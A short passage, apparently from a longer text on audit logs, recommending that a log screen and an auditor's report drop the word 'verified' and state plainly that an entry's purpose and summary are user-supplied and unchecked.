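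The developer can reduce the risk by dropping the word "verified". The screen that shows the Rivera entry could instead read: "Unchanged since filing. Name taken from the login. Purpose and summary supplied by the user, unchecked." The auditor's published report should use the same words, because most people who rely on it will never open the log.
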